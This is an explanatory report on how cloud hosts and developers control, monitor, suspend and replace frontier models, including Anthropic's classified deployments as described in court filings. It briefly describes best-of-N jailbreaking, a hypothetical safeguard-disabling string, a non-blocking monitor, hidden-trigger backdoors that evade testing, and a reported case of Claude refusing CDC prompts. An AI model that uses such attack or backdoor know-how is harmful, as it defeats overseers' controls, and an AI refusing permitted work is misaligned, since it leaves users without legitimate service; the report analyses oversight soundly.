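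Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes two options for customers. In the Azure-hosted option, Microsoft's infrastructure does everything from receiving the request to computing the answer. In the other, Anthropic's infrastructure does the processing, possibly outside Azure. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation and help site, Microsoft still manages the billing and the endpoint (the address to which customers' programs send requests) when Anthropic does the hosting.

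Anthropic operates the Azure-hosted option on Microsoft's hardware, which makes it closer to OpenAI's own service on rented Azure computers than to the OpenAI models Microsoft sells. InfoQ (2026) reports that European customers repeatedly encounter this distinction. It quotes an engineer, Gregor Beuster, who expects German companies to be unhappy that Anthropic is the operator and says they approve OpenAI's models on Azure much more easily.

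Anthropic's role as operator on Foundry makes it easier to withdraw a model. Anthropic could probably stop the model without Microsoft's help, and Microsoft could probably stop it by closing the endpoint. The model therefore runs only as long as both companies allow it. On Bedrock, by contrast, AWS is technically able to keep a model running against the developer's wishes.

Custody of the weights is less clear. Microsoft has physical control of the Azure machines, and Anthropic, as operator, presumably has at least some administrative control. None of these accounts establishes whether Microsoft's staff could copy the weights or which company could delete them.

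### Claude on Google Vertex AI

Google develops and hosts its own Gemini models on Vertex AI, which Anthropic now calls Google Cloud's Agent Platform. Claude is there as a partner's model, and the evidence about who runs it is indirect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains where the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models. Data from Google's platform stays in Google Cloud, just as data from Bedrock stays in AWS, and customers turn on retention through Google's settings.

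This suggests that Google runs its copy much as AWS does, but doesn't prove it, because the location of the data does not always reveal who operates the model. On Foundry's Azure-hosted option, for example, Azure machines process the prompts while Anthropic operates the model. Anthropic's explanation also covers only customers' data, not who can delete the weights.

### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

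AWS now lists OpenAI's models on Bedrock, as OpenAI's April 2026 agreement with Microsoft allows. AWS says its deployment accounts apply to every developer and makes no exception for OpenAI. AWS therefore probably holds the weights and runs the models itself, though it does not say so for OpenAI specifically. If so, OpenAI would need cooperation from AWS as well as Microsoft to stop a dangerous model.

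Bedrock also offers OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Deleting them from Bedrock would achieve little, because AWS or any AWS customer could download the published weights again.

AWS sells Anthropic's models, but not OpenAI's, through AWS Marketplace, its online shop for other companies' products. This difference affects how customers manage their subscriptions but does not indicate who controls the weights.

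### What Anthropic can learn about misuse

A developer that runs its own service can read suspicious prompts, subject to its privacy promises, but traditionally it could not do so on Bedrock. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that automated classifiers looked for harmful content and that AWS might share the resulting metrics with developers, but never the prompts or answers. Anthropic might therefore have learned that misuse was rising without seeing how people were doing it.

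That changed when AWS required customers to accept a setting called "provider_data_share" before using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. InfoQ reported that this setting sent prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. The report was right at the time. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* confirms that Anthropic received the data, and AWS warned in its launch announcement that the data would leave its security boundary.

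Anthropic wanted the data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends a model hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each version may look harmless or like an isolated failure, but together they are easy to recognise. Attackers can also spread an espionage campaign over many sessions and accounts.

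Many customers objected. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that Bedrock's whole value was its neutral position between companies and developers, and that without that neutrality Bedrock was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". A German user called the requirement a deal breaker. Hospitals also faced a legal problem, because their agreements on health data were with AWS, not Anthropic.

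AWS has since stopped sharing the data with developers. By July, Anthropic was already saying that the data stayed in AWS. The newer text of AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS reviews the data itself and that sharing with developers is "not supported today". The old setting still exists but no longer sends anything to the developer. AWS gives no reason for the change, though the complaints are an obvious possible reason.

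Mythos 5 may be an exception, because its entry in the AWS user guide, *Claude Mythos 5*, still tells customers to turn on sharing. The entry could be out of date, since the newer retention rules name only Fable models.

Under the current text of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review whatever a classifier flags. For OpenAI's models, other than those with published weights, AWS keeps only flagged traffic and checks it automatically. AWS doesn't share either set of traffic with the developer. The current text omits the earlier sentence about metrics, so it is unclear whether developers still receive them.

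Anthropic therefore depends on AWS to detect and report attacks on Bedrock. Anthropic might see the same attack on its own service, but a careful attacker could use only Bedrock. AWS's reviewers are also likely to know less than Anthropic's about how Claude fails, so they may miss the significance of a strange prompt. The June arrangement gave Anthropic better evidence for deciding whether to withdraw a model, but AWS kept the weights and the ability to shut the model off.

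Anthropic is now planning a different compromise for large companies. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search the logs for serious misuse and send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Eligible customers are exempt from retention on Bedrock until the end of 2026 while Anthropic prepares the scheme.

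This should work well against a thief who has stolen an employee's password, because the customer will want to catch the thief. It would work less well if the customer were misusing the model. It could also leave Anthropic poorly informed about a flaw that affects many customers, unless those customers report what they find or the automated systems pass on some general information. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether either will happen.

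### Enforcing the developer's restrictions through a host

A developer that does not hold the copy of its model can still set conditions that the host enforces. The clearest example is data retention, which Anthropic requires. Bedrock rejects any request for Fable 5 from a customer who has not turned it on. For a time, Anthropic also decided which Claude customers could be exempt, according to an intermediate version of AWS's *Data retention*.

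Restrictions on who may use a model are harder to enforce. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies majority-owned by companies based in those countries, wherever they operate. AWS can control where it runs a model, but that does not reveal who owns the customer. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could send requests to a data centre in Virginia.

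Anthropic requires customers to complete a form before they first use Claude on Bedrock. It asks for the company's name, website, industry, intended users and planned uses, but not who owns the company. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, except in GovCloud, its regions for US government work, where access depends on the answers. Customers who use a second endpoint, called bedrock-mantle, don't need to fill it in. AWS may check ownership in other ways, but this form could give an investigator little more than a name to start from.

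The June 2026 ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 posed a similar problem. A host's records list the paying company but usually not the nationality of each employee who enters a prompt. That may be one reason Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

The table sets out the position for each service. "Probably" marks an inference from the companies' descriptions.

| Service | Custody of the weights | Who runs the model | What the developer sees | Who can switch it off |
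|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No prompts or answers under current rules; Mythos 5 may differ | AWS, at Anthropic's request or by its own decision |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock | Probably AWS | Probably AWS | No prompts or answers | Probably AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Prompts and answers, within its privacy rules | Anthropic; AWS could probably block sign-in |
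| Claude on Vertex AI | Probably Google | Probably Google | Unclear; retained data stays in Google Cloud | Probably Google |
| Claude on Foundry, Azure-hosted | Microsoft has the hardware; administrative control is unclear | Anthropic | Probably prompts and answers, as data processor | Probably either company |
| Claude on Foundry, Anthropic-hosted | Probably Anthropic | Anthropic | Prompts and answers, within its privacy rules | Anthropic; Microsoft could probably close the endpoint |

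## What cloud terms say about suspending, replacing and removing a model

The published contracts let cloud companies stop serving a dangerous model with little or no notice, and they let Anthropic cut off individual customers. No known published term requires a cloud company to stop serving a model to all customers when its developer asks. The contracts between developers and cloud companies may include such a duty, but most of them are secret.

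### Three contracts for one model

A bank that uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock depends on three contracts. Anthropic's contract with AWS covers the supply of the model, and AWS's contract with the bank covers the use of Bedrock. The third is between the bank and Anthropic, because Anthropic is the legal seller of Claude on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS sells some other developers' models itself, including Alibaba's Qwen, and passes on the developer's licence to the customer.

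AWS and Anthropic publish their standard customer terms but not their contract with each other. If AWS cuts the bank off for a reason listed in the customer terms, the bank will struggle to win a claim because it agreed to those terms. The customer terms don't show whether Anthropic can require AWS to cut the bank off, since the bank's consent creates no obligation between AWS and Anthropic. A large bank may also have negotiated different terms.

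The nearest public equivalent of the contract between Anthropic and AWS is the standard agreement for sellers on AWS Marketplace. It lets AWS remove any product at any time and for any reason. AWS may also bar a seller with 30 days' written notice, after which the seller must keep serving existing subscribers for at least 90 days. If a seller removes its own product, AWS stops new subscriptions, but the seller must support existing customers for at least 90 days.

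These rules make sense for accounting software, where the main danger to buyers is that the product disappears. They would work badly for a model that helped users break into computer networks, because the host could drop it at will while the developer had to support it for three months. Anthropic is such an important supplier that it has almost certainly negotiated its own terms, but the Marketplace rules for sellers may have been the starting point, since AWS applies the rules for buyers to Claude on Bedrock.

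### Anthropic's rights against its customers

Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, in the August 2025 version published by AWS, let it suspend a customer's access for reasons that include a "risk to or attack on" its services, a breach of the usage policy, a legal prohibition and a material increase in costs. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer, though not necessarily in advance, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It can also end the contract with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service.

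A dangerous flaw in a model does not clearly fall under these grounds. A "risk to" the services most naturally means a threat to Anthropic's own systems, but the flaw might instead harm a third party, such as a hospital that a user hacks with Claude's help. Anthropic could argue that bypassing a model's safeguards is an attack on the service. It could also suspend the users it catches, but the model would remain available to everyone else.

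Anthropic may not need the suspension clause to withdraw a single model. Its terms let customers use its services "as available" and do not promise any particular model. A customer who lost one version of Claude but could still use the others would have little basis for complaint under them.

AWS would still have to carry out the suspension. This was more explicit in an older version of the terms, dated 17 September 2024, which the software company Contrast Security keeps on its website (Anthropic, 2024). Under that version, Anthropic "may require that AWS suspend Customer's access" on much the same grounds as today, and would "request that AWS resume" the service once the problem was over. The difference between "require" and "request" suggests that Anthropic's contract with AWS let it insist that AWS suspend access, but not that AWS restore it.

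This is the best published evidence that Anthropic has had any right to instruct AWS, but AWS was not a party to the document and so was not bound by it. The clause also covered one customer's access at a time. In principle, Anthropic could have used it against every customer at once, since a risk to the services need not be any customer's fault, but AWS might have objected that this amounted to withdrawing the model.

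The clause in the 2025 version no longer mentions AWS and allows Anthropic to suspend the customer. Anthropic probably didn't give up a right by making this change. Much of the newer text refers to Anthropic's own service and even its consumer products, so its lawyers seem to have adapted a general contract.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe both Bedrock and Vertex AI as platforms "hosted and managed" by the cloud company, as an earlier version also did. Google therefore runs its copy of Claude on Vertex AI much as AWS does on Bedrock, a point that Anthropic's data rules left open. The terms do not list Microsoft Foundry among these platforms, which fits Anthropic's role as operator there.

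Anthropic disclaims responsibility for cloud companies' changes and warns that these could materially affect customers. It also requires customers to comply with their agreements with the cloud company. Google's right to suspend a customer or drop Claude therefore depends on its agreement with that customer. The unpublished contract between Anthropic and Google determines whether Anthropic could make Google stop.

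Anthropic has more freedom to withdraw models that it offers only through trusted-access programmes, which customers must apply to join. It can suspend or end such a programme after giving whatever notice the programme's terms require, if any. The most dangerous models are the most likely to be offered this way, so their users may have the weakest claim to continued access.

### AWS's rights against its customers

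AWS can act without any request from the developer. In its Customer Agreement, which AWS (2026) last revised on 1 June, it promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a "material functionality" of a service. Lawyers could argue about whether one model among many on Bedrock is a material functionality. In an emergency the argument would hardly matter, because AWS does not have to give the 12 months' notice if it needs to:

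- address an emergency, or a risk of harm to its services or to AWS itself;
- respond to claims or to a loss of rights in someone else's intellectual property;
- comply with the law.

In these cases AWS owes customers only as much notice as is reasonably practicable. The first exception appears to cover an emergency of any kind, but a "risk of harm" only if it threatens AWS or its services. A flaw that someone was already using to attack hospitals would surely qualify as an emergency. One that a researcher had demonstrated but nobody had yet exploited might not, although AWS could argue that selling a model with a known defect exposed the company itself to harm.

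If Anthropic could end AWS's licence, the second exception would let AWS drop Claude immediately without breaking its promise to customers. Whether Anthropic may end the licence because of a flaw in its own model depends on the unpublished contract.

AWS has further rights over models that other companies sell on Bedrock. Under its Service Terms dated 11 May (AWS, 2026), it may drop a Marketplace listing without notice. To disable a product a customer has already bought, AWS must reasonably determine that the product may violate a policy, regulation or law. If a flaw in Claude broke no such rule, AWS could clearly stop selling the model to new customers, but it would probably have to rely on the emergency exception to cut off existing ones. AWS has revised the Service Terms since May, and ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of contract changes, lists a version dated 13 October.

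The power to suspend one customer is broader in some ways. AWS may suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS's services or to anyone else. But the clause refers to the customer's use, so to suspend every customer, AWS would have to argue that each one's use was risky. That might be true of a model that attacked other computers without prompting, but the argument would be weak for a model that misbehaved only when someone entered a secret string.

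AWS may also terminate a customer's entire agreement immediately if a technology supplier ends its relationship with AWS or requires a change in how AWS provides the technology. The clause shows that AWS expects some suppliers to have that power, but it covers all suppliers, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic does. If AWS used the clause to withdraw Claude, the customer would also lose its databases and servers.

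AWS may end a customer's whole agreement to comply with the "requests of governmental entities", but the legal exception to its 12 months' notice for discontinuing a function covers only compliance with law. An informal call from the White House would therefore not let AWS use that exception to drop a model without notice, though AWS might treat the warning behind the call as an emergency.

The risk of lawsuits should not deter AWS much. Its standard agreement excludes liability for the unavailability of its services, apart from any credits owed under service guarantees. It also caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A customer with a negotiated contract could have stronger rights.

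The terms allow a provider to repair a model more readily than to remove it. AWS may apply patches, bug fixes and upgrades to its services and need not give notice of emergency maintenance. Adding a filter around a model looks like ordinary maintenance. Replacing the weights under the same name would be harder to describe as maintenance, because customers could receive noticeably different answers.

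Customers' fine-tuned versions have more protection. AWS promises each customer exclusive use of its customised model, bars the developer from access to it, and limits its own access to what it needs to run Bedrock or comply with the law. AWS could presumably refuse to run a customised model built on a faulty one. It would find it harder to reconcile its promise with a request from Anthropic to inspect or delete that model, unless a court or the government ordered it.

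The published terms also leave open whether AWS must delete the original weights. Anthropic's customer contract requires each party to destroy the other's confidential information on request, except for copies in automated backups. If its contract with AWS has a similar clause, Anthropic might be able to demand deletion of the weights even without a recall clause. Confidentiality clauses of this kind are common in commercial contracts, but AWS is unlikely to have accepted one that let Anthropic end the licence at will.

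### How long a model is supposed to last

Companies that build software around a model want to know when it will be retired, so cloud companies and developers publish lifecycle policies. These set a minimum period of availability, a notice period before retirement, or both.

| Service | Minimum availability | Notice before retirement | Safety exception in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own service | None stated | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Yes, for safety or compliance |
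| Bedrock, models launched before 7 September 2026 | 12 months | 6 months | None stated |
| Bedrock, models launched since then | Until the date on the model's card, where it has one | 6 months or 45 days | None stated in general; GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's exceptions |
| Microsoft Foundry | 18 months, or less for some partners' models | 60 days; 30 days for previews | Yes, for compliance or security |

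OpenAI's notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". It has also given less notice than promised without explaining why. In October 2026 it gave customers three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its policy is to give six months for generally available models.

AWS is less explicit. Under its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* policy, a model launched before 7 September 2026 stays on Bedrock for at least 12 months. It spends at least six of those months in a "Legacy" state, in which existing customers can keep using it but new customers cannot start. The policy has no exception for danger, but AWS revoked access to Fable 5 three days after launch at Anthropic's request, which was backed by a government order.

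The Customer Agreement probably explains why AWS could do so. AWS describes that agreement and the policies it incorporates as the entire contract with the customer, so a lifecycle page in a user guide may not be part of the contract. Even if the page is, the Customer Agreement prevails over any inconsistent policy, and its exceptions for emergencies and legal compliance should still apply.

AWS has also shortened the six-month period without any apparent emergency. It moved Claude 3 Haiku into the Legacy state in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore on 10 October 2026 and scheduled its removal for 13 November, less than five weeks later. Customers in its main American and European regions had received six months. The published periods are best understood as normal practice, and the host can shorten them.

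Some customers can keep using a model after it is retired. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Bedrock rejects requests after the end date unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer. OpenAI invites customers who want to use a model after its shutdown to ask about dedicated capacity. A developer that found a serious flaw in a model could refuse new arrangements, but it might already have promised some customers more time.

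Each host also sets its own retirement dates. AWS tells customers that only its dates apply on Bedrock, even if the developer has announced others. For example, OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, along with customers' fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. Under Microsoft's schedule as of May 2026, the original had already been retired from its standard service, but fine-tuned versions would run until 1 October 2027. Customers could therefore use fine-tuned versions on Microsoft's service for more than eight months after OpenAI's shutdown.

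Customers who reserve capacity on Bedrock could end up disputing the bill for a model they can no longer use. Under what AWS calls provisioned throughput, they pay for a fixed amount of computing over a set term and cannot cancel, even if they end their agreement with AWS. AWS does not promise in that clause to keep a particular model available for the whole term. AWS promises a partial refund for some other reserved services if it ends the programme, but the Bedrock clause contains no such promise.

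### Emergency retirement and forced replacement at Microsoft

Microsoft has the clearest published power to remove a model quickly. If a model turns out to have "compliance or security issues", Microsoft may retire it as an emergency, with "shortened notice". Its lifecycle policy sets no minimum for this notice and refers customers to the Azure terms for details. Microsoft also does not define "security issues". A flaw that helped users write malicious code would probably count, but a tendency to give dangerous medical advice might not.

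Microsoft holds the right to retire a model in an emergency. OpenAI could report a flaw and recommend retirement, but the policy does not require Microsoft to agree. Any such duty would have to come from the licence between the two companies, whose published summaries contain no recall clause.

The policy covers partners' models as well as those Microsoft sells directly, so Microsoft could presumably retire Claude in the same way. It would seldom need to act first, because Anthropic could stop the model itself.

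A cloud provider can replace a model without the customer's active consent. When Microsoft retires a model, it automatically moves customers on its standard services to the successor, one region at a time. In March 2026, for example, it moved users of two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but their software then stops working when the old model retires. Users of preview models cannot opt out, and Microsoft either upgrades them or ends their access.

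Customers with reserved capacity have to move themselves. Microsoft can transfer their traffic in 20 to 30 minutes without an interruption, but testing takes longer, and Microsoft normally gives these customers about 30 days to try the successor on the reserved service. An emergency retirement could leave them no time to test, and there might be no successor available if OpenAI had not yet corrected the flaw.

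### Government regions

AWS and Microsoft both run separate regions for government customers, which are not necessarily classified. AWS GovCloud has additional terms, which AWS makes available only in the GovCloud management console. Those terms could restrict sudden withdrawals or make them easier. AWS's older lifecycle tables list one GovCloud retirement, which followed the ordinary schedule. AWS retired Claude 3 Haiku in both US GovCloud regions on 10 September 2026, the same day as in the main commercial regions, after six months' notice.

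Microsoft gives government customers less time and fewer options than commercial customers when it replaces a model. Azure's government clouds typically offer only one version of each model, with a 30-day overlap when a new version arrives. Commercial customers can normally test a replacement for about 90 days on the global service, which the government clouds do not have. Microsoft's lifecycle policy does not exempt government clouds from emergency retirement, so an agency could lose the only version it has. It would then have to switch to a different model, and not every commercial model is available in the government clouds.

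### A severe flaw on day 0

Suppose that on 1 December 2026, day 0, OpenAI discovers that a string of characters disables the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic finds the same flaw in a Claude model. Both companies can stop the models on their own services that day, because OpenAI's notice policy allows it and Anthropic does not promise its customers a particular model.

OpenAI then asks AWS to stop serving Astra on Bedrock. If AWS accepts that the flaw is an emergency, it may stop serving the model on day 0, with whatever notice is practicable. If AWS is not convinced, no published clause obliges it to act, and its ordinary policy applies. A six-month notice period could end on 1 June 2027, but AWS promises in its *GPT-6 Astra* card that the model will not reach end of life before 8 September 2027 (day 281). The flawed model could therefore remain available on Bedrock for more than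 nine months, and AWS could retire it later than September.

On Foundry, Microsoft may announce an emergency retirement immediately. The model then stops after "shortened notice", for which the lifecycle policy sets no minimum length. If Microsoft disagrees with OpenAI about the danger, the model follows the ordinary schedule and retires 18 months after launch.

Anthropic's second route on Bedrock is through its contracts with customers. On day 0 it can notify them that it is suspending their access, but it needs AWS to enforce the suspension. It can also end every customer's contract with 30 days' notice. By day 30 those customers would have no right to use any Claude model, including the safe ones, under those terms. But Bedrock would keep answering their requests until AWS blocked them. If the Marketplace rules for sellers applied, Anthropic might also have to support existing customers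 until day 90.

In the table, "Unpublished" means that any duty to the developer would have to come from a contract the companies have not released.

| Service | When may the host stop it for everyone? | When must the host stop it at the developer's request? | When would ordinary retirement come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock | Day 0, as an emergency | Unpublished | Day 281 at the earliest |
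| GPT-6 Astra on Foundry | Possibly day 0, by emergency retirement | Unpublished | 18 months after launch |
| Claude on Bedrock | Day 0, as an emergency | Unpublished | Day 182 with six months' notice, or later if its card sets a later date |
| Claude on Vertex AI | Depends on Google's agreement with customers | Unpublished | Depends on Google's policy |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Day 0; AWS may discontinue it at any time | Unpublished, but Anthropic can stop the model itself | No minimum period in AWS's terms |
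| Claude on Foundry | Possibly day 0, by emergency retirement | Unpublished, but Anthropic can stop the model itself | 18 months after launch, or less if Anthropic sets a shorter period |

A government order could bring any of these dates forward, because AWS's exceptions cover compliance with law and Microsoft's cover compliance issues. Without an order, the developer's main task on day 0 is to persuade the host to act, and the host may want to test the flaw itself before it cuts off paying customers.

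The result on Bedrock would be different for GPT-6.1 Sol. AWS sets no minimum period for that model and tells customers that it follows OpenAI's lifecycle terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance. If OpenAI retired the model on day 0 for safety reasons, AWS would be expected to follow, and customers would have no guaranteed date to rely on. AWS makes this statement to its customers, so it does not by itself give OpenAI an enforceable right. Still, no other published Bedrock policy comes as close to letting the developer decide when a model must be removed. AWS probably agreed the arrangement with OpenAI before publishing it.

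## How a model is installed and replaced on a classified network

Anthropic supplies a model for the Pentagon's classified networks by handing over a finished copy, which other organisations test, approve and run. Anthropic cannot then change the copy, switch it off or see how people use it, according to sworn evidence that the government did not rebut in a California lawsuit. If the company discovered a dangerous flaw, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a new model, but the old one would keep running until someone who controlled the machines stopped it.

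Most of the public evidence comes from *Anthropic v. Department of War*, two lawsuits that Anthropic filed in March 2026 to challenge its designation as a supply-chain risk. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called, had justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic could disable its model during a military operation. To answer that claim, Anthropic had to describe in court what it can do to a model after delivery.

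### From delivery to approval

Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a line of Claude models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners' platforms. Anthropic trains these models to handle classified material, which its commercial models may refuse, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the fullest account of the installation process. Anthropic first supplies the model to the department or to a prime contractor, a company that holds a main contract and may hire subcontractors. The cloud provider and the department then test the model's security and evaluate its behaviour. Evaluators give it prompts that imitate the work it will do and compare its answers with model baselines and human responses.

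Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to the department's feedback and requests. This is presumably the last stage at which Anthropic can change the model's behaviour at the department's request. The department then decides whether to approve the model for operational use.

Approving a model is separate from clearing the company that makes it. The department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. A replacement model would probably not require that vetting again, but it would need its own tests and approval.

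### Why Anthropic cannot reach the running copy

After approval, the model runs as a fixed copy with the weights that Anthropic delivered. Because the copy receives no further training, it cannot "drift" in the way a department memorandum had warned, with Claude getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. It can still become less useful as its knowledge goes out of date. Its answers can also vary, because they depend on the documents and tools that users give it, and often on randomness in how the software chooses words.

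Anthropic would need access to the department's systems to alter or stop the copy, and it told the appeals court that it has none. Its staff cannot log into them, and it has no back door or remote kill switch.

Anthropic also cannot see the department's prompts, but it may hear about a use in other ways. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, stated in a declaration that one of the company's executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation in a comment to one of the department's software vendors. The California court could not tell from the record what had worried the executive, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to the use. An executive could learn of an operation from a partner or the press, but a company cannot rely on such chance reports to detect misuse.

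Anthropic acknowledges in its brief that the department could give cleared Anthropic engineers access to a model deployed on the network, under the department's oversight. An engineer with that access might help repair a fault or, in principle, cause one. Anthropic's claim to have no access therefore means that it has none without the department's permission.

### The monitor in Claude Gov

Anthropic's commercial models have safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a prompt or affect the model's behaviour.

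If Anthropic warned the department about a new attack, officials with access to the scores could still use them to look for suspicious prompts. But a monitor designed to recognise known attacks might give a new one a low score, and Anthropic would not know.

Anthropic also could not use the monitor for a repair like the filter it added to Claude Fable 5, because the monitor cannot block anything. The department or its contractor could put a separate filter in front of the model, but they would have to install and test it.

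This arrangement suits a customer that does not want a private company to read secret prompts or interrupt an operation. It also means that Anthropic's safety staff, who are best able to interpret an odd pattern of scores, normally never see one.

### Why an update means a new model

Anthropic cannot patch Claude, according to the California court, and must instead train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Programmers can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines, but a model's behaviour depends on a vast number of weights acting together. Engineers usually cannot identify the few weights that cause a bad answer and change them without risking side effects elsewhere. Even a short period of extra training produces a different set of weights, and a version that resists an attack that worked on the old one might be worse at analysing intelligence reports.

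The department therefore cannot assume that its earlier test results still apply. Each replacement goes through the same sequence as the original, with new tests by the cloud provider and the department and a new approval decision. Anthropic states in its brief that it cannot push "undisclosed or unsanctioned changes" to a deployed model. It can update the model only with the department's agreement.

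Like other customers, the department may hesitate to replace a model that its work depends on, and the new one could have undiscovered faults. An official might reasonably keep a model with a known flaw for a while rather than switch to an unfamiliar one, especially during a military operation.

The software around a model is easier to change than the model itself. An administrator can add a filter, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany each prompt or disconnect a tool without changing the weights. On a classified network, the department or its contractor would have to make those changes. Either may be able to reduce a danger long before Anthropic has a corrected model ready.

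Anthropic also needs to find out when something is wrong. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix it. On a classified network, the prompt that revealed a fault might be classified, so only cleared staff could receive a full report.

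### How strong the evidence is

Most of this account comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic wanted to prove it could not interfere with military operations, and the California court did not cite any independent inspection of the network to confirm what he said.

The government's response makes his account more credible. The department had every reason to contradict him and, because it controls its own networks, was well placed to do so. Instead, its lawyers relied on his description of the testing in one of their own arguments. Michael's position also changed. On 17 March 2026 he declared that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

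The court called Anthropic's evidence "unrebutted", meaning that the government had offered nothing in that case to contradict it, not that the judge had independently established how the network works. She wrote that the declaration added clarity but she did not need it to find the designation unlawful under administrative law.

The government did challenge part of the account in the other lawsuit, before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges asked whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery of the models or their updates. Michael then submitted another declaration describing ways he believed the company could do so both before and after delivery. In its brief, Anthropic replied that his claims about its influence had no basis in fact and that any engineers with access would be working for the department. The judges ruled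 for the government on 25 September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their ruling that the designation was lawful does not necessarily mean they found that Anthropic can control a deployed model.

Press reports add little on this point. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* reports what Anthropic told the appeals court, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

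There is good evidence on the central question of whether Anthropic can access a classified network and stop Claude. It comes from a witness with a stake in the outcome, but the opponent best placed to expose any falsehood abandoned the point in California. The evidence covers only the arrangements in early 2026, and a later contract could give a developer more or less access.

### Influence through the next model

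Anthropic has much more influence over a model before delivery than afterwards. It chooses the training data, decides which behaviour to reward and could train the model to refuse certain tasks. The government made this its main argument in California. It feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to reflect the company's own moral judgements, or "poison" it by training it to misbehave.

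The department's tests should catch an obvious change. If Anthropic trained the next Claude to refuse questions about military targets, evaluators who asked such questions would soon notice. A model that misbehaved only after an unusual phrase or in rare circumstances would be much harder to catch, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and nobody can yet read a model's weights and list everything it will do. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao raised the department's concern about this opacity at a hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

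Anthropic answered that the department decides whether to install each new model, and that all large language models are opaque, including those of its competitors. The company also argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's contract terms and kept its place in the supply chain. That argument is a strong reply to the accusation that Anthropic itself was hostile, but it does not address the risk that a rogue employee, or an intruder who tampers with the training data, could plant a hidden fault without the company's knowledge.

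In California, the government offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss a planted fault. The judge also noted that many other suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The government was right that a developer could influence its next model in ways that are hard to detect, but it did not show that Anthropic was more likely to do so than anyone else.

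The department can avoid this risk by keeping the model it has already tested, but that model may soon be outdated. Katsas remarked at the hearing that AI "three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". This gives a developer some bargaining power, because it can decline to supply the next model, but it cannot use that power to delete the copy an agency already has.

### Classified clouds and government-owned machines

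A model on a classified network may run in a cloud company's classified region or on government-owned hardware. The developer may have no direct access in either case. To get the model stopped, the developer would have to persuade the cloud company in the first case and an agency or its contractor in the second.

OpenAI's GPT-4 is an early example of a model in a company-run system. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed it for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no connection to the internet. A Microsoft executive described the model as static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them. The agencies still had to test and accredit the service. Ramasamy later described a very similar arrangement for Claude. OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's staff to stop or replace the model, and Microsoft would presumably have needed the government's consent.

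Amodei (2026) nevertheless wrote, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models in the government's classified networks. This is consistent with the Bloomberg report if he was counting only developers that supplied their own models, since Microsoft installed GPT-4.

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that, with Microsoft's help, it would put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a government-owned supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other national laboratories would use the model. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, planned to run it on a classified network, so the laboratory would hold a copy of the weights. OpenAI would have to ask the laboratory or its owner, the Department of Energy, to delete that copy.

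The evidence for both cases comes from company announcements and press reports, which are weaker than the sworn testimony about Claude Gov. These sources are enough to establish the basic arrangement at the time, but not what OpenAI or Microsoft could do to either copy today.

A cloud company has more commercial reason than a weapons laboratory to cooperate with a developer. But it also has obligations to the agency, and its staff might not be allowed to shut down a model the agency wants to keep.

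### No remote sabotage and no remote repair

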